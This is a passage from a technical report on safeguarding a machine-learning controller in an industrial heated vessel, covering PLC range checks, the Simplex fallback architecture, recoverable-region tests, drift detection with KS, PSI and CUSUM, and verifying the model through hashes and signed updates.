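The limits also need checks. The list gives the example of someone maliciously changing an alarm timer from 1.3 seconds to 5 minutes. The vessel's monitor has a similar timer, which makes it wait 2 seconds for confirmation. If that wait were changed to 5 minutes, the liquid could warm by 30 °C before the monitor acted. The program should reject any value outside a narrow range, such as 1 to 3 seconds. The list also recommends putting alarm thresholds and interlocks in the PLC and using the operator's screen only to display them, since changes to the screen's software often get less scrutiny.

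The PLC should also enforce the permitted range for setpoints. At the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, the control system accepted a value far above what the process needed and, according to the list, physically impossible to achieve. If the vessel's model or an operator can change the 80 °C setpoint, the PLC should reject any value outside a range such as 78 to 82 °C.

### The Simplex architecture

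All these checks leave open what happens once the monitor has taken the valve away from the model. The usual pattern for this is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe (here the model);
- a simple controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly (here the fallback);
- a monitor that decides which of them controls the equipment.

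Lui Sha set out the principle in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 1994 work by Sha and others, which aimed to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical equipment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the safety layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, but the paper is a research agenda and does not test the proposal.

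For the vessel, the engineers only have to show that the fallback works, that the monitor switches in time, and that the model cannot interfere with either. The vendor can then change the model as often as it likes without invalidating this argument, provided that the fallback, the monitor and the plant stay the same.

"In time" has a precise meaning. The recoverable region is the set of process states from which the fallback can still bring the process back to safety. If the monitor waits until the process has left this region, even a perfect fallback comes too late. The switch limit must therefore lie inside the region, not at its edge, because the process keeps moving during the delay. In the vessel, the fallback can cope with a reading of up to

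95 − 3 − 0.5 = 91.5 °C

if it takes effect at once. The switch limit of 90.5 °C lies 1 °C inside that edge, which is how far the liquid can warm in 10 seconds.

The recoverable region is specific to one fallback and one plant. If the heating valve sticks open, no controller that uses this valve can cool the vessel, so no recoverable region remains. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha address this weakness in *RSimplex*, noting that a physical failure can change how the system behaves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. If the valve sticks, the vessel still depends on the safety system and its separate shut-off valve.

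### Testing whether a state is recoverable

The 91.5 °C figure is based on the hottest possible heating surface. When the surface is cooler, less heat is left to flow into the liquid, so the fallback could handle a higher temperature. A more exact test must therefore use several quantities together.

A common method is to draw an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, inside the recoverable region. The state x is a list of numbers that measure how far the process is from its target. P is a symmetric table of numbers, a matrix, that sets the size and tilt of the ellipsoid. The monitor multiplies them to get a single number, xᵀPx ("x-transpose P x"), which is 0 at the target and grows in every direction away from it. As long as

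xᵀPx < 1,

the state is inside the ellipsoid and the fallback can recover it.

For the vessel, let x₁ be the number of degrees by which the liquid is above 80 °C and x₂ the number of degrees by which the heating surface is hotter than usual. Suppose the engineers have found that an ellipse with half-widths of 13 °C and 40 °C fits inside the recoverable region. P then has 1/13² and 1/40² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the test becomes

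(x₁ ÷ 13)² + (x₂ ÷ 40)² < 1.

With the liquid at 92 °C and the metal at its usual temperature, the result is 0.85, and the fallback can still act in time. If the metal is 20 °C hotter than usual, the result is 0.85 + 0.25 = 1.10, and the fallback would act too late. A limit on the liquid's temperature alone could not distinguish these two states and would have to treat both as dangerous.

If the liquid is at 90.5 °C and the metal is still 20 °C too hot, the result is 0.90, so the present state passes. But the fallback needs 10 seconds to take effect, and by then the liquid may be at 91.5 °C, where the result is 1.03, which fails. The monitor should therefore test the state it predicts for the end of the delay. Here it would have to switch at about 90.3 °C, slightly earlier than the simple calculation requires, because the ellipse doesn't quite fill the recoverable region.

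That caution is deliberate, because an ellipsoid that extends beyond the recoverable region could let the model keep control until recovery is impossible, whereas one that is too small only causes unnecessary switches. But because the ellipsoid is symmetrical, the vessel's test also fails at 67 °C, where the liquid is too cold but harmless. During start-up from cold, the engineers would need a different test or would have to leave the model switched off.

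### The pendulum experiment

Nesti and colleagues used this test on a Furuta pendulum, a laboratory device in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a freely swinging pole at its end upright. The state consists of the angles of the arm and the pole and the speeds at which those angles change. The researchers trained a small neural network with 769 adjustable numbers in simulation and used it as the high-performance controller. The fallback was a simple formula that multiplied each of the four state values' deviation from its target by a fixed factor.

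The network and the fallback ran on one chip, but in isolated partitions. The network ran under Linux and had no direct access to the sensors or the motor. The fallback and the monitor ran under a real-time operating system, which read the sensors, passed the state to the network and determined whether to use its output. The control task ran every 4 milliseconds and the monitor every 2. The monitor also checked whether the network had delivered a fresh output.

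When xᵀPx reached 1, the monitor switched to the fallback. It returned control to the network only when the value had fallen below 0.1, so that the two controllers didn't alternate rapidly at the boundary. In the reported run, a push sent the pole towards instability while the network was in control. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back, and the network then resumed control.

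Calculating xᵀPx for the test took less than 0.4 microseconds. The complete exchange with the network took up to 3.976 milliseconds in 10,000 samples, only 0.024 milliseconds less than the 4-millisecond period. A later run could exceed this measured maximum, so the check for fresh outputs is essential to the design.

The researchers tested whether the ellipsoid was small enough by sampling points on its boundary in simulation and varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%. They found no point from which the fallback failed, though they note that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

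The researchers also left out the prediction. Their monitor tested only the current state, so a bad command could have carried the pole from inside the ellipsoid to a point beyond recovery before the next check. They ignored this possibility because the timing was tight and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. It never happened in their experiments, but they say that a design should account for it, and an industrial monitor should include the prediction. The experiment shows that a real device can run the mechanism at high speed, but it does not give a failure rate.

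Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, later tested whether a monitor would switch away from a robot's main controller in time. They had a wheeled robot follow a path, required it to stay within 1 metre of the line, and reversed the main controller's steering commands. Predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs of an idealised simulation, but even five steps were too few in a more realistic simulation with slipping wheels and noisy sensors.

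With one step of prediction, the real robot strayed more than 5 metres in every configuration. With ten steps, it stayed within 1 metre when either fallback controller was used alone, but there were three violations when the monitor could switch between the two. Only 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, worked in every configuration. The mathematics was the same each time, but the real robot responded more slowly and less exactly than the equations assumed. The vessel's engineers should expect a similar gap, so they need to measure the 10-second delay and the 3 °C overshoot on the vessel itself. Figures calculated from the equipment's data sheets may be too optimistic.

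### Correcting single outputs instead of switching

Simplex replaces the whole controller, even if only one output was bad. A safety filter instead leaves the model in control and changes each unsafe output as little as possible.

For the vessel, a filter could reduce the permitted heating rate as the liquid approaches 90.5 °C. For example, each second it could let the temperature rise by one hundredth of the remaining difference. At 80.5 °C the difference is 10 °C, so the filter allows 0.1 °C per second, which is the fastest rise possible, and does not restrict the valve. At 85.5 °C it allows 0.05 °C per second, which corresponds to a 70% valve opening. The cap falls to 55% at 88 °C and to 40% at 90.5 °C, where that opening holds the temperature steady. The model can still set any lower opening.

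The filter is gentler than a switch, but it requires an accurate figure for how much heat each valve opening delivers. If someone cleans the heating surface, a 40% opening that used to hold the temperature steady will now raise it, and the filter will let the vessel drift past the limit. The Simplex monitor requires only the fastest temperature rise, the delay, the overshoot and the sensor error.

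Jäger and colleagues also note that a filter for complicated equipment may not finish in time, because it has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. Near the boundary, it can switch its corrections on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. Another approach blends the outputs of the model and the fallback, giving the fallback more weight as the equipment nears an unsafe state. This makes the commands smoother, but the two controllers can cancel each other out, and it is hard to prove that the mixture is safe even when the fallback alone is.

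Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) suggest an intermediate step in *Synergistic Simplex*, a design for self-driving vehicles that Sha also worked on. When an output breaks a safety constraint, the safety layer sends the constraint back to the model and requests a new output. It uses the second output if that passes the check, and otherwise overrides the model. They prove that the result is always safe if the check is sound, the system starts in a safe state and a safe action is always available. For the vessel, another attempt would take one second, in which the temperature would change by at most 0.1 °C. But the vessel's model would have to accept constraints as an input, because an ordinary trained controller gives the same output for the same readings.

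The methods can work together. A clamp or a filter suits occasional excessive commands, and a switch suits a model that keeps producing them. However, correcting outputs can hide the fault. If the PLC reduces every third command without reporting it, the temperature looks normal and nobody investigates. The program should count its corrections and trigger the fallback when there are too many, for example ten in a minute.

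### Fixed limits and limits that depend on conditions

The vessel's fixed limit of 90.5 °C applies at all times, so it has to suit the worst conditions. When a lot of cold liquid is flowing in, the vessel cannot heat up as fast. If the fastest rise is then 0.05 °C per second, the same calculation gives a switch limit of 91 °C with a 10-second delay and 88.5 °C with a 60-second delay. A limit that follows the inflow would therefore be 0.5 °C higher than the fixed limit of 90.5 °C for the 10-second delay, and 3 °C higher than the fixed limit of 85.5 °C for the 60-second delay.

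Jäger and colleagues developed such a method for their robot, whose fallback recovers more easily on some bends than on others. Before the robot runs, they divide the path's possible curvatures into narrow ranges and calculate a recoverable region for each. This takes more than an hour and a half of computing for each version of the fallback. While the robot is moving, the monitor looks up which curvatures may occur before a recovery is complete, and accepts a state only if it is recoverable for all of them. A fixed limit has to work for every curvature, so it usually allows fewer states than this method and never more. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

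The monitor must know the conditions, which is a weakness. The robot estimates curvature from nearby points on the path. Using many points can make it underestimate a sharp bend and switch too late, while using few lets noise cause unnecessary switches. The vessel would also depend on a flow meter, and a meter error could raise the limit when it should be low. If a pump can stop without warning, the monitor can't rely on the present inflow either. It has to assume the lowest inflow that could occur during the delay and the recovery. That may well be zero, in which case adjusting the limit to the inflow gives no advantage.

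The vessel's engineers keep the fixed limit of 90.5 °C because half a degree does not justify an extra sensor, extra code and another signal that an attacker could falsify. A conditional limit makes more sense where conditions change slowly and predictably and a fixed limit would take control away from the model during much of its normal work. The fixed limit would do that here if nobody could shorten the 60-second delay.

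## Detecting drift

The 90.5 °C limit takes effect only once the liquid is overheating, but drift can show in the plant's data weeks or months earlier. Engineers who look for drift also have to find out what changed, because cold weather, a dirty heating surface and a faulty sensor need different responses.

### Changes in the inputs, the process and the sensors

Let x be the readings a model receives and y the outcome it should predict. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) defines real drift as a change in p(y | x), the probability of each outcome given the readings. Virtual drift is a change in p(x), how often each reading occurs, while p(y | x) stays the same. Sensor faults deserve separate treatment because they change which physical state a given reading represents.

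Suppose the vessel's model also reads the temperature of the incoming liquid. This is normally 20 °C, and a 40% valve opening then holds the vessel at 80 °C. In a cold winter the incoming liquid cools to 14 °C, so it has to be heated by 66 °C instead of 60 °C, and the required opening rises to 44%. This is virtual drift, and the model remains accurate if its training data included cold weeks. Deposits on the heating surface can also raise the required opening to 44% while the incoming liquid is still at 20 °C. This is real drift, because the relation the model learned no longer holds.

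Drift in the temperature sensor is harder to notice. If the sensor comes to read 2 °C low, the model still keeps the reading at 80 °C, so the temperature record looks the same as before. The liquid is really at 82 °C, and the valve opening rises only to about 41%.

| Change | Incoming liquid | Valve opening | Heat balance | Control and safety sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold winter | 14 °C instead of 20 °C | 44% | Agrees with the readings | Agree |
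| Deposits on the heating surface | Unchanged | 44% | Disagrees | Agree |
| Control sensor reads 2 °C low | Unchanged | About 41% | Almost agrees | Differ by 2 °C |

The vessel has no flow meter, so a larger inflow would look the same as deposits in the data. The maintenance log may help more than another statistic in telling them apart. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to diagnose errors in soft sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity the plant cannot measure continuously, such as a concentration. A language model takes in shift logs, maintenance records and some process signals, and classifies the cause of an error as a constant sensor offset, a change in the sensor's scale, a different load, a faster or slower process, or a changed relation between the soft sensor's internal state and the quantity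 it estimates.

The system then applies a small, bounded correction to the estimate. In tests on a mineral thickening process and a public dataset on penicillin fermentation, the correction reduced the average error by more than 20% under major shifts. When the evidence is weak, the system returns to the original model. This avoids a bad correction but leaves any real drift uncorrected, so the original model cannot serve as the vessel's fallback.

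Drift also differs in speed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. Cleaning the vessel's heating surface causes abrupt drift. A new raw material causes gradual drift if it arrives in a few deliveries at first and later in all of them. Deposits that build up cause incremental drift, and cold winters cause recurring drift.

Slow changes are common in plants. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists ageing equipment, degrading sensors and varying materials among their causes. Slow changes are also harder to detect than abrupt ones. When Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets, the detectors generally did worse on gradual drift.

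### What a monitor can measure

| Signal | Example in the vessel | Needs the true outcome? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | Temperature of the incoming liquid | No | Deposits, which leave this input unchanged |
| Model outputs | Daily average valve opening | No | Errors that leave the average opening almost unchanged |
| Prediction error | Forecast temperature minus the later reading | Yes | A biased sensor, which also falsifies the "true" outcome |
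| Disagreement with a physical model | Valve opening compared with the heat balance | No | Anything that the physical model leaves out |

Prediction error is the most direct measure of whether a model still works, but it requires labelled outcomes (records of what the model should have predicted), which can arrive late. At a Swedish steelworks, Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin tested a model that uses the first two minutes of a vacuum pump's cycle to predict the lowest pressure at the end (*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, 2025). A cycle lasts up to 20 minutes, so the true value can arrive 18 minutes after the prediction. For soft sensors, Zong and colleagues note that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days. A forecast of when the vessel's heating surface will need cleaning may take months to confirm.

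Some labels are also too rare to rely on. Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues study a model that predicts radio interference so that a transmitter can avoid errors (*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, 2026). These errors are extremely rare in normal operation, and waiting for enough of them would mean allowing the failures that the system should prevent. The vessel's engineers likewise cannot wait for a series of overheated batches to learn that their model has drifted.

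Drift in a controller is also hard to detect because there is no record of the "correct" valve position for each second. The engineers can instead use the heat balance from the plausibility checks, but track much smaller mismatches over hours and weeks.

Input and output distributions are the easiest signals to set up because monitoring them requires neither labels nor knowledge of the physics. They can reveal a change before errors become large. But a higher average valve opening could be either drift or the model's correct response to cold weather, so someone has to compare it with the other signals.

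Thresholds for prediction errors don't transfer well from one model to another. Iovine and colleagues applied the same detector, CUSUM (explained below), to the errors of three models on an artificial dataset with gradual drift. It missed 60% of the drifts with one model and 30% with another.

### Comparing two batches of readings

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a new batch of readings with a reference batch from a period when the model worked well. Let F(z) be the share of readings in a batch that are no higher than z. The test looks for the value of z at which the two batches differ most:

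D = maximum over all z of |F_reference(z) − F_new(z)|.

Suppose half of the reference valve openings are 40% or lower, but only 30% of the new ones are. If the gap is no larger at any other opening, D is 0.20. The engineers raise an alarm when D is larger than chance would usually produce. For two large batches of n independent readings each, chance alone produces a D above about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ n) 5% of the time. With 200 readings in each batch, this limit is 0.136, so a D of 0.20 triggers an alarm.

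The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, first sorts the readings into bins:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − reference share) × ln(new share ÷ reference share).

Engineers often choose ten bins that each hold 10% of the reference readings. Suppose the highest bin now holds 25% of the readings, the three lowest hold 5% each, and the others still hold 10%. The highest bin contributes 0.15 × ln 2.5 = 0.137 and each of the three lowest contributes 0.05 × ln 2 = 0.035. The total is 0.24, above the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

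That fixed threshold does not adjust for batch size. In a small batch, chance alone fills the bins unevenly. With ten bins and a large reference set, the average index without any drift is roughly 9 divided by the batch size. That is 0.18 for 50 readings, almost at the threshold, and 0.045 for 200.

### False alarms when nothing has changed

Singh (2026) measured this effect in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* by simulating 30 days of monitoring with one batch a day and repeating each run with five random seeds. On drift-free days, the batches were random samples from the reference data, so any alarm on those days was false.

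Singh tested drift detection by gradually shifting one feature, age, by a total of 5, 10, 15 or 20 years over ten days. The study covered five methods, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the PSI. Two others, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD), compare all features at once. The fifth, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to tell new data from old and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds.

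| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batch size 50 | False-alarm days out of 30, batch size 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

The PSI raised false alarms on every drift-free day with batches of 50 readings, on 29 days with batches of 100 and on 12.2 days with batches of 150. It raised none with batches of 300 or more. Chance variation across ten equal bins does not fully explain the 29 days, because it should produce an average PSI of only about 0.09 with batches of 100. The data have 14 features, which may give the PSI many chances a day to cross the threshold, and rare categories may cause further false alarms.

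MMD raised few false alarms but never detected the drift, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a detector works. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had the best balance. It took 7.4 days on average to detect the 5-year shift and 2.0 days to detect the 20-year shift.

The general warning about small batches should carry over to plant data, but a limit of 200 readings may not. Singh used census records from the Adult Income dataset, and the simulated batches consist of independent random samples, whereas plant readings depend on the ones before them.

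The text also contradicts the tables on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables give identical figures with and without it for all three detectors concerned. There were few false alarms to reduce, since these detectors alarmed on at most 0.6 days out of 30 on average. A single test a day at the stated 5% rate should produce about 1.5 false-alarm days over the same period. The paper also gives the corrected rate for 14 features as about 0.007, although 0.05 ÷ 14 is about 0.0036. These discrepancies make the study a poor basis for deciding whether the correction is worthwhile.

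### CUSUM: adding up small deviations

Batch tests ignore the order of the readings and have to wait for a full batch. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, updates its result with every reading and is well suited to small shifts that persist. For a shift in one direction, the calculation is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k).

Here z_t is the latest reading's distance from the normal average, in standard deviations. The allowance k makes the sum tend back to zero while nothing has changed. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

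For the vessel, the monitor could calculate once a minute how much faster the liquid warmed than the heat balance predicts. Suppose this difference normally averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C per minute, and that a shift of one standard deviation corresponds to the extra heat from opening the valve by one more percentage point. With k = 0.5, four successive differences of 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 standard deviations bring the running sum to 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. Each difference is within normal variation, but together they start to suggest a shift.

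An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of readings until an alarm:

L = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²), where b = h + 1.166 and Δ = shift − k.

Without drift, the shift is 0 and Δ is −0.5. With a threshold of 5 and independent, normally distributed readings once a minute, the average time to a false alarm is

(e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 938 minutes, or about 16 hours.

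After a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is +0.5 and the average time to detection is

(e^−6.166 + 6.166 − 1) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 10 minutes.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average detection time, shift of 1 standard deviation | Average detection time, shift of 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 16 hours | About 10 minutes | About 38 minutes |
| 8 | About 13 days | About 16 minutes | About 84 minutes |

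(For the smaller shift Δ is zero, and the formula becomes L = b².)

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes false alarms 20 times rarer but detection only about 1.6 times slower. Mahmood and colleagues describe the general rule that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only linearly. A threshold of 8 is therefore better for slow drift in the vessel, where six more minutes hardly matter and operators would soon stop paying attention to a false alarm every 16 hours.

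Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, checked the approximation with 10,000 simulated runs per case. For a shift of one standard deviation, it was within about 2% of the simulated detection times. It was less accurate for large shifts, which are easy to detect anyway. In one case at 3.5 standard deviations, it gave 1.50 readings instead of 1.73.

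In the simulations, the standard deviation of the time between false alarms was almost as large as the average. At a threshold of 5, the vessel therefore has roughly a 6% chance of a false alarm within the first hour, even though the average is 16 hours. If the engineers add a second CUSUM to detect too little heat, the average time between false alarms halves to about 8 hours.

### Why plant data breaks these figures

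Siegmund's approximation assumes that each reading is independent of the one before. A vessel of hot liquid changes temperature slowly, and a disturbance such as a larger inflow lasts for many minutes, so if one minute's difference from the heat balance is high, the next will probably be high too. The CUSUM then counts the same disturbance several times.

If consecutive differences have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further minute, the variance of a long sum is (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 3 times as large as for independent differences. With this variance, Siegmund's formula gives about 40 minutes between false alarms at a threshold of 5, instead of 16 hours. The 40 minutes is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula was not made for correlated data. Even so, a moderate correlation can make a reasonable-looking threshold useless.

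Vanhatalo et al. (2015) point out that correlation affects both the false-alarm rate and the ability to detect shifts. They attribute the correlation to frequent sampling and process dynamics. Sampling the vessel every second instead of every minute would therefore add far less information than the 60-fold increase in readings suggests.

*Optimization design of the CUSUM and EWMA charts for autocorrelated processes* describes one remedy, which is to adjust the alarm limits to account for the correlation. Another is to predict each reading from the previous ones and monitor only the prediction error. The engineers could also take readings less often. If readings ten minutes apart are practically independent, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 6.5 days and detects the one-standard-deviation shift in about 103 minutes, which is still fast enough for deposits that build up over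 months.

Whichever remedy they choose, the engineers should run the detector on a long record of normal operation and count the false alarms. A short record gives an unreliable count. If the true rate is one false alarm every 13 days, 90 days of data will contain about seven on average, but could easily contain four or ten. The record should also cover start-ups, different products, summer and winter.

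### Drift detection and the temperature limit

Even a well-tuned drift detector cannot replace the 90.5 °C limit. Suppose the valve sticks fully open and the liquid warms by 6 °C per minute. This is so abnormal that the CUSUM will raise an alarm at its next reading, but that reading may be almost a minute away, and liquid already at 85 °C reaches 90.5 °C in 55 seconds. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on batches of 200 one-minute readings is much slower, because each batch takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to fill.

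The temperature limit takes effect within 10 seconds, and the safety system covers a stuck valve. Neither protection requires an estimate of what is normal. The drift detector can therefore be slow, and its alarm can start an investigation instead of an immediate switch to the fallback, as long as the process limits remain in force.

### Thresholds that adapt

A fixed drift threshold can be too sensitive in one season and too lax in another. Bayram and colleagues tried an adaptive method at Uddeholm, the steelworks with the vacuum pumps. Their software divides the pressure data into windows and measures how much each window's distribution differs from a reference. If the difference is unusual compared with those of earlier windows, the software treats it as drift and retrains the model.

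The average error of the pressure predictions was just under 0.51 with the most responsive of three settings, compared with just under 0.58 for the best version that retrained at fixed intervals. Bayram and colleagues report 12% better performance overall than a baseline without retraining or data-quality checks.

This is useful evidence from a real industrial process, but it doesn't show how many of the drift alarms were correct. The 12% also includes the effect of removing poor data before training. More frequent retraining gave better predictions here, so an unnecessary alarm apparently did little harm. In the vessel, though, every retrained model is a model change, and someone has to approve it before it may control the valve.

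Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that the best changing threshold performs at least as well as the best fixed one. This follows because a fixed threshold is a changing threshold that stays constant. Finding good values while the system is running is harder.

Their algorithm runs three versions of the model after each alarm. One adapts as if the drift had begun a step earlier, one adapts to the current data, and one does not adapt. The algorithm compares their accuracy over the next few batches. If the unadapted version does best, the alarm was probably false and the algorithm raises the threshold. If the version with the earlier adaptation does best, it makes the detector more sensitive. On a dataset of airline records, this cut one detector's alarms from 36 to 3 and raised average accuracy from 48.64% to 58.31%.

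The comparison requires labelled outcomes soon after each alarm. It also suits forecasting better than control. Three forecasts can all be checked against the same outcome, but only one of three models can move the vessel's valve, so how the other two would have affected the temperature remains unknown.

An adaptive threshold or reference can also adjust to the drift it should detect. Suppose deposits raise the necessary valve opening by half a percentage point per week, and the monitor compares the current opening with the average of the last four weeks. The difference stays at about one percentage point, so the monitor raises no alarm. After a year, the opening has risen by 26 percentage points, from 40% to 66%, close to the 70% cap. The engineers should therefore also compare current data with a fixed baseline, the data they used to approve the model.

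Waiting for several alarms in a row is a simpler way to avoid reacting to brief disturbances. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining a soft sensor when a measure exceeds its threshold for a set number of consecutive windows, or when performance has fallen by a set percentage. If each daily test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 8,000. Slow disturbances make consecutive false alarms more likely, and requiring three daily alarms means that real drift takes at least three days to confirm.

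### Harmless drift and hidden harm

With enough data, a statistical test will detect changes that are too small to matter. For two batches each holding a day's 86,400 valve openings, the formula for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a limit of about 0.0065, so a shift of less than one percentage point in the distribution could trigger an alarm. Correlation between readings makes this limit even less meaningful. It is better to set the smallest change that matters, such as a mismatch in the heat balance worth two percentage points of valve opening.

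Larger changes can be harmless too. In a cold-rolling mill, which thins steel between rollers, a switch to a new product changes many readings at once, but a failing bearing can do the same. In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) studied how to tell the two apart, using a simulator based on measurements from a steel company. They warn that software that adapts to every change could learn to treat a failure as normal.

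They therefore leave the final judgement to a person, who sees how strongly each reading influences the model before and after the change. In their example, the influence of one electrical current reading shifted noticeably as a bearing began to fail. An expert would still need to check the raw signal and the repair history. For the vessel, a production schedule and a maintenance log would settle many such cases quickly.

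Responding to correctly detected drift can also do harm. Lu and colleagues prove that even a detector with no delay and no false alarms may not lead to the most accurate model. If a change is very slight, retraining can erase useful knowledge and reduce accuracy more than the drift did.

Conversely, a model can fail badly without any obvious sign. In a wireless simulation, Mahmood and colleagues used a model meant to predict an upper limit for interference correctly 99% of the time. After the interference changed, the model without updates was right only 59% to 75% of the time in most scenarios, and less than half the time for one type of change. Its predictions still looked plausible.

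Averages can hide harm in the same way. Suppose the vessel's model has become dangerous only during start-up, when it opens the valve too far for 30 minutes once a month. Those minutes make up about 0.07% of the month's readings, so neither the PSI nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect them in a monthly batch. The engineers should monitor start-up, normal running and cleaning separately, and compare each start-up with earlier ones. Even then, 12 start-ups a year are too few for reliable statistics, so during start-up the vessel depends mainly on its process limits.

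## Detecting a changed or replaced model

Drift detection looks for changes in the plant around an unchanged model. If the model itself changes, drift statistics may take hours or days to show it, and they may never show it if the new model behaves differently only during start-up. Engineers can find out much sooner by checking directly whether the device still runs the model they approved.

### Six kinds of change

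Most direct checks rely on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

| Change | Example in the heated vessel | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved update | Engineers install a retrained model | Hashes, compared with the newly approved ones |
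| Silent vendor update | The controller downloads new preprocessing overnight | Hash of the preprocessing files |
| Change to a cloud-hosted model | The vendor retrains its online model that forecasts when to clean the heating surface | Test inputs, because the plant cannot read the files |
| Wrong file | A technician loads the model for a larger vessel next door | Hash of the model file |
| Memory corruption | An electrical fault flips one bit of the running model | Hash of the copy in memory |
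| Malicious replacement | An attacker installs a model that overheats the liquid on a certain date | Signature check, or a hash from trusted hardware |

The wrong file is easy to overlook because the vendor made and signed it, and it works well in the other vessel.

### What the approved manifest covers

A manifest is a signed list of everything that determines the model's output, with a hash or version number for each item. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, November 2026) recommends one for every device. It should describe the model, preprocessing, runtime, accelerator configuration and allowed versions.

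A hash of the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) would miss many dangerous changes. For example, the vendor update whose preprocessing expected temperatures in Fahrenheit could leave the weights unchanged.

The settings of an accelerator, a chip that speeds up a model's calculations, matter for a similar reason. Many accelerators use 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. If these values cover temperatures from 0 to 150 °C, each step is about 0.6 °C. If someone changes the range to 0 to 600 °C, each step becomes about 2.4 °C, and the model receives the same value for 80 °C and 81 °C.

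In *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) propose an even more detailed manifest for a text-search device, including the compiled graph (the model as translated for the accelerator), the firmware version and the exact byte format of the output. They also want the device to check the manifest against a policy from someone other than the publisher, because a publisher's signature shows who declared a configuration but not that anyone else agreed to it. The vessel's engineers can arrange this by testing the vendor's package and signing their own manifest for it.

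A fixed hash can only verify a model whose weights don't change. If the vessel's model kept learning in service, its weights would keep changing and every check would fail. The engineers therefore freeze the model after training and treat each retrained version as a new model.

### Signed updates and authenticated boot

The vendor signs each update with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before it installs anything. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model is any good. The update that treated Celsius as Fahrenheit could have had a valid signature, and so could a malicious model signed with a stolen vendor key.

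Old versions keep their valid signatures, so an attacker could reinstall one that has a known weakness. Rollback protection prevents this by making the device record the highest version number it has installed and reject anything lower. It also stops engineers from undoing a bad update. If version 7 is faulty, the device will reject version 6. Engineers can solve this by signing the old model again as version 8, and they should have this package ready before they install version 7.

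Authenticated boot checks software signatures each time the device starts. A small program in protected memory checks the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after it, and so on. This proves that the device started with approved software. *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 Foundational Requirement-3 Assessment details* (Kumar, Nieddu and Balakumar, 2025) describes how the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), a Linux base for industrial devices, does this. CIP checks the bootloader and an image containing the operating system's core, and it does not start firmware signed with an unauthorised key.

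A model stored outside the image verified at boot needs its own check. Authenticated boot also does not detect changes made after start-up, and an industrial controller may run for a year without a restart.

### Hashes at load and at intervals

The device should hash the model and the other files in the manifest whenever it loads them. This reveals a wrong file, a silent update or a damaged disk. It does not reveal later damage in memory, so the device should also hash the loaded copy at intervals.

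In the usual 32-bit format, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 1.0, or into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The larger error will probably produce an impossible valve command, which the PLC program rejects, but the smaller one may produce a plausible command that is wrong.

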